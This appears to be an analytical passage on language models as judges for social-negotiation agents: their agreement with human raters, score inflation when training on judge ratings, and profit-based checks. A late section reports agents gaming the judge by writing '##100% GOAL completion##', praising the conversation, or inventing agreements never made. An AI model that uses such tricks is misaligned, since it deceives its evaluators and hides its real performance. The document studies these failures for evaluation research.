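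The low correlations for secrets and social rules may understate how well GPT-4 agreed with human raters. Few characters gave away secrets or broke rules, and GPT-4 gave all four models tested average scores between −0.07 and −0.14 on these dimensions. When almost every score is 0, disagreement about one or two episodes can change the correlation a lot. But GPT-4 often gave higher scores than people did on both dimensions, so it probably overlooked some violations that people noticed.

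GPT-4 was generally too generous. More than 74% of its scores were within one standard deviation of the human score, but the rest were more often too high than too low. If a training program counted every score above some threshold as a success, this bias would produce more false positives than false negatives.

The raters agreed moderately with one another, with a Randolph's kappa of 0.503. This statistic resembles Cohen's kappa but assumes that a guessing rater would choose each of the k categories equally often, so chance agreement is 1/k. Because a kappa and a correlation measure different things, comparing 0.503 with 0.71 does not show that GPT-4 agreed with people better than people agreed with one another.

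GPT-4 also had the advantage of being compared with an average, which evens out the raters' individual views. Suppose that k raters' scores correlate with one another at ρ. The judge's expected correlation with any single rater is then

correlation with the average × √((1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k)

If there were three raters and ρ were 0.5 (both numbers are made up), 0.71 would become 0.71 × √(2/3), or about 0.58. This harder test applies to a labeler that has to match one user.

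On 20 especially difficult tasks, GPT-4 as a judge rated people above the GPT-4 agent for goal completion, so it didn't simply favor its own model. The agent averaged 4.85 when its partner was a person, while people averaged 5.95 with GPT-4 and 6.15 with each other. Human raters found similar trends. Some of the bargaining shows why people did better. An agent with a target price of $454 sometimes opened by offering that amount, so it could only end up at that price or above, while a person in the same role opened at $400.

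### Agreement on a written goal

GPT-4's ratings came closest to people's on goal completion, which makes sense because a goal like "Sell the car for at least $3,400" gives both the same fact to look for, whereas judging whether an agent is "natural and in character" is much more subjective. It probably also helped that the four models' average goal scores ranged from 4.10 to 7.62, which gave both people and GPT-4 real differences to detect.

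In the orchard study, the labeler had no such sentence and had to infer each participant's idea of respect. A user who wants $3,400 for a car can state nearly everything the labeler needs to know, so she can probably rely on the labeler more than a user who wants "respect" can.

Even when a goal is precise, the scale measures how far the agent succeeded without specifying how to score a near miss. If the buyer of the chair pays $82 instead of his target of $80, a rater could reasonably give him a 9 or a 5. A user might care a great deal about those two dollars or not at all.

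### Training on highly rated conversations

GPT-4's ratings were good enough for researchers to try training on them. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SOTOPIA-π*, improved Mistral-7B, a small model with 7 billion parameters, in four steps:

1. GPT-4 generates new social tasks that don't overlap with the test.
2. Two GPT-4 agents, or two copies of the small model, play each task with ten different pairs of characters.
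3. GPT-4 rates how well each character achieved its goal.
4. A program keeps the conversations with the best ratings and fine-tunes the small model on them.

The researchers trained the small model on GPT-4's conversations, which they call behavior cloning, and on its own conversations, which they call self-reinforcement. Their best version used behavior cloning first, then self-reinforcement on the top fifth of its own conversations for each task.

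Unlike in the learning loop that Kwon and colleagues used, the program here doesn't pass the score to the learning algorithm. But training a model on its own highest-rated conversations has much the same effect as giving a reward of 1 to the conversations kept and 0 to the rest. A conversation that GPT-4 overrates can enter the training set in place of a better one.

To test the results, GPT-4 and human raters scored the same 28 conversations for each agent, drawn from 14 hard scenarios. GPT-3.5 always played the partner. These are the average scores for goal completion:

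| Agent | GPT-4's rating | Human rating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, untrained | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.36 |
| Self-reinforcement only | 3.96 | 3.32 | 0.64 |
| Cloning only | 4.82 | 3.55 | 1.27 |
| Cloning, then self-reinforcement | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.21 | 4.08 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 |

GPT-4 rated the best small model almost as high as the GPT-4 agent, but human raters scored it nearly a full point lower than that agent. GPT-4 also rated the cloned model above GPT-3.5, while human raters put it below.

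Human raters confirmed that training had helped. They scored the best small model 1.40 points above the untrained one, which is 57% of the 2.46-point gain in GPT-4's ratings. They also gave it significantly higher scores for believability and relationships, although the program had selected conversations only for goal completion.

A simple model of selection predicts a loss of about this size. Suppose that the judge's score J equals the human score H plus an error E that has nothing to do with H. A conversation can then have a high J because it was good or because the judge overrated it. If the selected conversations are g points above average on J, and scores follow a bell curve, they are above average on H by only

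g · Var(H) / (Var(H) + Var(E)) = r² · g

where Var measures how much a quantity varies and r is the correlation between J and H. For the untrained Mistral model, r was 0.76, so r² is 0.58. If training passes on the good qualities and the overrated ones equally well, people should see 58% of the improvement. The match with 57% is partly luck, given so few conversations and a method that also copied another model. But the formula shows that a judge can overstate progress even if it has no bias on average and nobody tries to fool it.

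GPT-4 may also give higher ratings to conversations in its own style, which the small model learned through cloning. This can't be the whole explanation, because the difference between GPT-4's ratings and human ratings was only 0.64 for the GPT-4 agent but 1.27 for the model that imitated it. The small model may have learned to sound like a successful negotiator more easily than it learned to negotiate successfully.

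Training the small model also made GPT-4 worse at distinguishing that model's good conversations from its bad ones. GPT-4's goal scores had a correlation of 0.86 with human scores for the GPT-4 agent and 0.58 for the best small model. The 0.58 figure is quite uncertain because it comes from 28 conversations, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.26 to 0.78.

The human comparison should be read with the same caution. In the paper's test, the difference between 4.29 and 5.25 isn't statistically significant (p = 0.213). When GPT-4 rated a larger set of 140 conversations per agent on the hard scenarios, it gave the best small model 5.34 and the GPT-4 agent 5.92. The near tie in the smaller set was therefore partly chance. The widening difference between GPT-4's ratings and the human ratings is stronger evidence, because both cover the same conversations.

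When one model supplies the ratings for both training and testing, its mistakes influence what the agent learns and then raise the agent's score for having learned it. Wang and colleagues noticed this problem only because they had also paid people to rate the conversations.

### Who benefited from the conversations

The human raters also scored GPT-3.5, which played the partner in every conversation. The GPT-4 agent scored higher than its partner on achieving its goals, 5.25 to 3.64, while the best small model scored lower than its partner, 4.29 to 5.55.

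The researchers take the partner's improvement as a sign that the two sides reached agreement more often and both got what they needed. That could well be true, but the figures would also fit an agent that had learned to give in, which Kwon and colleagues would have called a push-over. Average goal completion doesn't distinguish between the two, even if every rating behind it is correct.

### What the human raters agreed on

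Two people rated each conversation in that study. They agreed on goal completion 80% of the time, with a Randolph's kappa of 0.60. On a scale with 11 possible scores, chance agreement would be 1/11, and 80% agreement would give a kappa of (0.80 − 0.09) / (1 − 0.09), or about 0.78. The reported value fits a chance agreement of one half, as (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. The researchers seem to have grouped the scores into two categories, perhaps high and low, before comparing them, so two raters who gave a 6 and a 10 may have counted as agreeing.

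The researchers also discarded ratings and collected new ones when two people differed too much, for example by more than five points on goal completion. This affected about 20% of the conversations rated. Some of those raters were probably careless, but the researchers noticed more disagreement when the conversation was poor, for instance when a character left abruptly, so some of the discarded ratings may have reflected real doubt about what had happened. Discarding them makes the published agreement higher than it would be between two people picked at random, and may also inflate GPT-4's agreement with the remaining ratings.

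### One judge for training, another for testing

One precaution is to test an agent with a different judge from the one used to train it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents*. They trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on ratings from Qwen2.5-72B, a larger open model, and tested them with GPT-4o as the judge.

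Their method rewards single replies. The judge estimates how far the character has achieved its goal before the reply (s) and after it, and g is the change. The program scales the change by how far the score could have moved in that direction:

progress = g / (10 − s) if the score rose, or g / s if it fell

reward = (progress + 1) / 2

| Goal score before the reply | After it | Reward |
|---|---|---|
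| 2 | 4 | 0.63 |
| 8 | 9 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.25 |

A one-point increase near the top of the scale therefore adds more to the reward than a two-point increase near the bottom. This encourages the agent to finish what it starts, but it also means that small rating errors can have a large effect on the reward. A judge that mistakes an 8 for a 9 adds 0.25.

The program then multiplies the reward by a factor that depends on the reply's length. Replies of 175 tokens (words or parts of words) or fewer keep the full reward, replies of 250 tokens keep half, and replies of 325 or more get nothing. The researchers added this factor after early agents wrote long replies without better strategy. When they removed it, one model used 1,617 tokens per turn instead of 647, and its goal score on the hard tasks fell from 7.85 to 7.56. The training judge had apparently scored longer replies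 higher, or at least not penalized them, while GPT-4o did not score them higher.

GPT-4o rated the best trained model 8.06 on the hard tasks and itself 6.97. Each model talked to a copy of itself, so the trained model also had a trained partner. When both models talked to GPT-4o instead, the trained model's lead fell from 1.09 points to 0.71.

The researchers also repeated part of the test with two more judges. The next table compares their training method with GRPO, the common method described earlier, on the hard tasks.

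| Judge | GRPO | Their method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.44 | 7.85 | 0.41 |
| Claude 4.0 Sonnet | 7.00 | 7.31 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8.44 | 8.58 | 0.14 |

All three judges rated the same method higher, but their scores weren't interchangeable. Claude gave the better agent a lower score than GPT-4o gave the worse one. With a pass mark of 8, both agents' average scores would have failed with two of the judges and passed with the third.

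This check is weaker than it looks because both agents had trained on Qwen's ratings. If that training taught them something that language models overrate and people don't, both agents' scores would rise and their order could stay the same. A comparison with an agent that had never trained on such ratings would have been more informative. Wang, Li and colleagues also point out that nobody had checked the two additional judges against human ratings in this environment. Even for GPT-4o, they relied on the original study, which had tested an older GPT-4.

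Three people compared conversations in pairs without knowing which agent had produced them. They preferred the new method to GRPO and two other trained agents for goal completion, relationships and material benefits. They agreed with one another 73% of the time, while guessing would give between 33% and 50%, depending on how one counts ties. They didn't compare GPT-4o, so the claim that the small model beats it still depends on a language model's ratings.

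The same study lists tricks that the researchers had seen agents use during their experiments. Some agents wrote "##100% GOAL completion##" or praised the conversation as perfect. Others opened by claiming that the two sides had already agreed, or ended by summarizing an agreement that nobody had made. The raters looked for these patterns in the final conversations and found none. Crude cheating is therefore unlikely, though the agents could have used a trick that wasn't on the list.

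### Judges and the rules of a game

Games make it possible to check a model's ratings without human raters, because the rules decide who won. In *SOCIALGYM*, He, Zhou and Sap (2026) had ten language models play 22 games of bargaining, bluffing, cooperation and hidden roles, in 4,588 episodes. They then had another model, Qwen3.8-27B, read the transcripts and rate every player on SOTOPIA's seven dimensions.

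For the 18 competitive games, the researchers compared every pair of players who finished the same episode with different results. In 92.5% of the 15,501 pairs, the player with the better result also had the higher average rating (ties in the ratings counted as half). Random guessing would have scored 50%.

The transcripts included the outcome, so the judge often needed only to read who had won. Similarly, GPT-3 labeled Alice as competitive from a record that ended with both sides' points. The result shows that a current judge can use such information reliably, but it might not be able to tell from the conversation alone who had played better.

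Without the goal score, agreement fell to 81.0%, which is still high for ratings of believability, relationships and similar qualities. Better players may have behaved more believably, and material benefits naturally go with winning. The judge may also have given winners higher scores for everything because the transcripts showed that they had won. Rating the same transcripts with the result removed would distinguish between these explanations.

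The models' average ratings over all their episodes had a rank correlation of 0.98 with their places in the competitive ranking. This is better evidence that a judge can rank models than that it can supply rewards for training. Each model played about a thousand competitive episodes, so many of the errors in single ratings cancel out in the average. An agent in training gets its reward from one episode at a time, so it learns from those errors too.

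The games also provide some evidence about secrecy, the dimension on which GPT-4 had agreed least with people in SOTOPIA. In a game called Chameleon, most players know a secret word and give clues to show each other that they know it, without revealing it to an opponent who doesn't. A program can check whether the clues contain the word. Models that did well on PrivacyLens, a separate test of whether a model handles private information appropriately, tended to keep the word out of their clues (a correlation of 0.76). The judge's secrecy ratings, which covered six games including Chameleon, had almost the same correlation with PrivacyLens (0.77).

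The judge therefore seems to have detected real differences in secrecy, although the comparison is indirect and covers only ten models. It had many more leaks to detect than GPT-4 did in SOTOPIA. The GPT-4o agent named the secret word during the discussion in 96% of its Chameleon games. An exact word is also easier to spot than a hint about someone's private life.

### Profit in place of a judge

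For some negotiations, a program can compute what each side gained. Wang, Li and colleagues had the agents they had trained on Qwen's ratings play a sale game and a version of the ultimatum game against GPT-4o, without further training. Each result is an average over 1,600 runs.

| Agent | Game | Own profit | Both sides' profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, untrained | Sale | 11.90 | 13.87 |
| Qwen 7B, trained | Sale | 17.94 | 23.96 |
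| Qwen 7B, untrained | Ultimatum | 14.23 | 32.68 |
| Qwen 7B, trained | Ultimatum | 35.71 | 79.23 |
| Llama 8B, untrained | Sale | 3.12 | 3.82 |
| Llama 8B, trained | Sale | 15.57 | 24.00 |
| Llama 8B, untrained | Ultimatum | 14.43 | 22.41 |
| Llama 8B, trained | Ultimatum | 34.91 | 76.42 |

The trained agents' own profits rose in all four cases. No judge decided these numbers, so they are better evidence of useful learning than any of the ratings. Agents trained with GRPO on the same ratings gained nearly as much, which suggests that most of the benefit came from the rewards and the earlier fine-tuning rather than the new training method.

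In the ultimatum game, Qwen's share of the combined profit barely changed, from 44% to 45%. In the other three cases, the agent's share fell although its own profit rose. The simplest explanation is that the trained agents closed more deals instead of negotiating better terms. That would resemble the result in *SOTOPIA-π*, where the best small model's partner also did well.

If profit is all the user cares about, she could train an agent on it directly and avoid a judge's errors. The agent would then have no reason to bargain in the way she prefers. If it kept repeating an unfair proposal, as the agents that Kwon and colleagues trained on points did, the reward would penalize this only when doing so lost a deal. A user who wants both a good deal and a polite negotiator would also need to label politeness and decide how much profit it is worth.

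Even a computed result depends on someone's choice of objective. In a bargaining game in He and colleagues' collection, GPT-5-mini accepted 81% of the offers that gave it less than half the tokens. GPT-4o rejected 78% of such offers, giving up tokens to deny its opponent a larger gain. The rules rank players by who ends up with more tokens, so they favor GPT-4o's approach. A user who wanted as many tokens as possible would prefer GPT-5-mini's approach, and a reward based on winning would train her agent to reject offers she would want it to accept.
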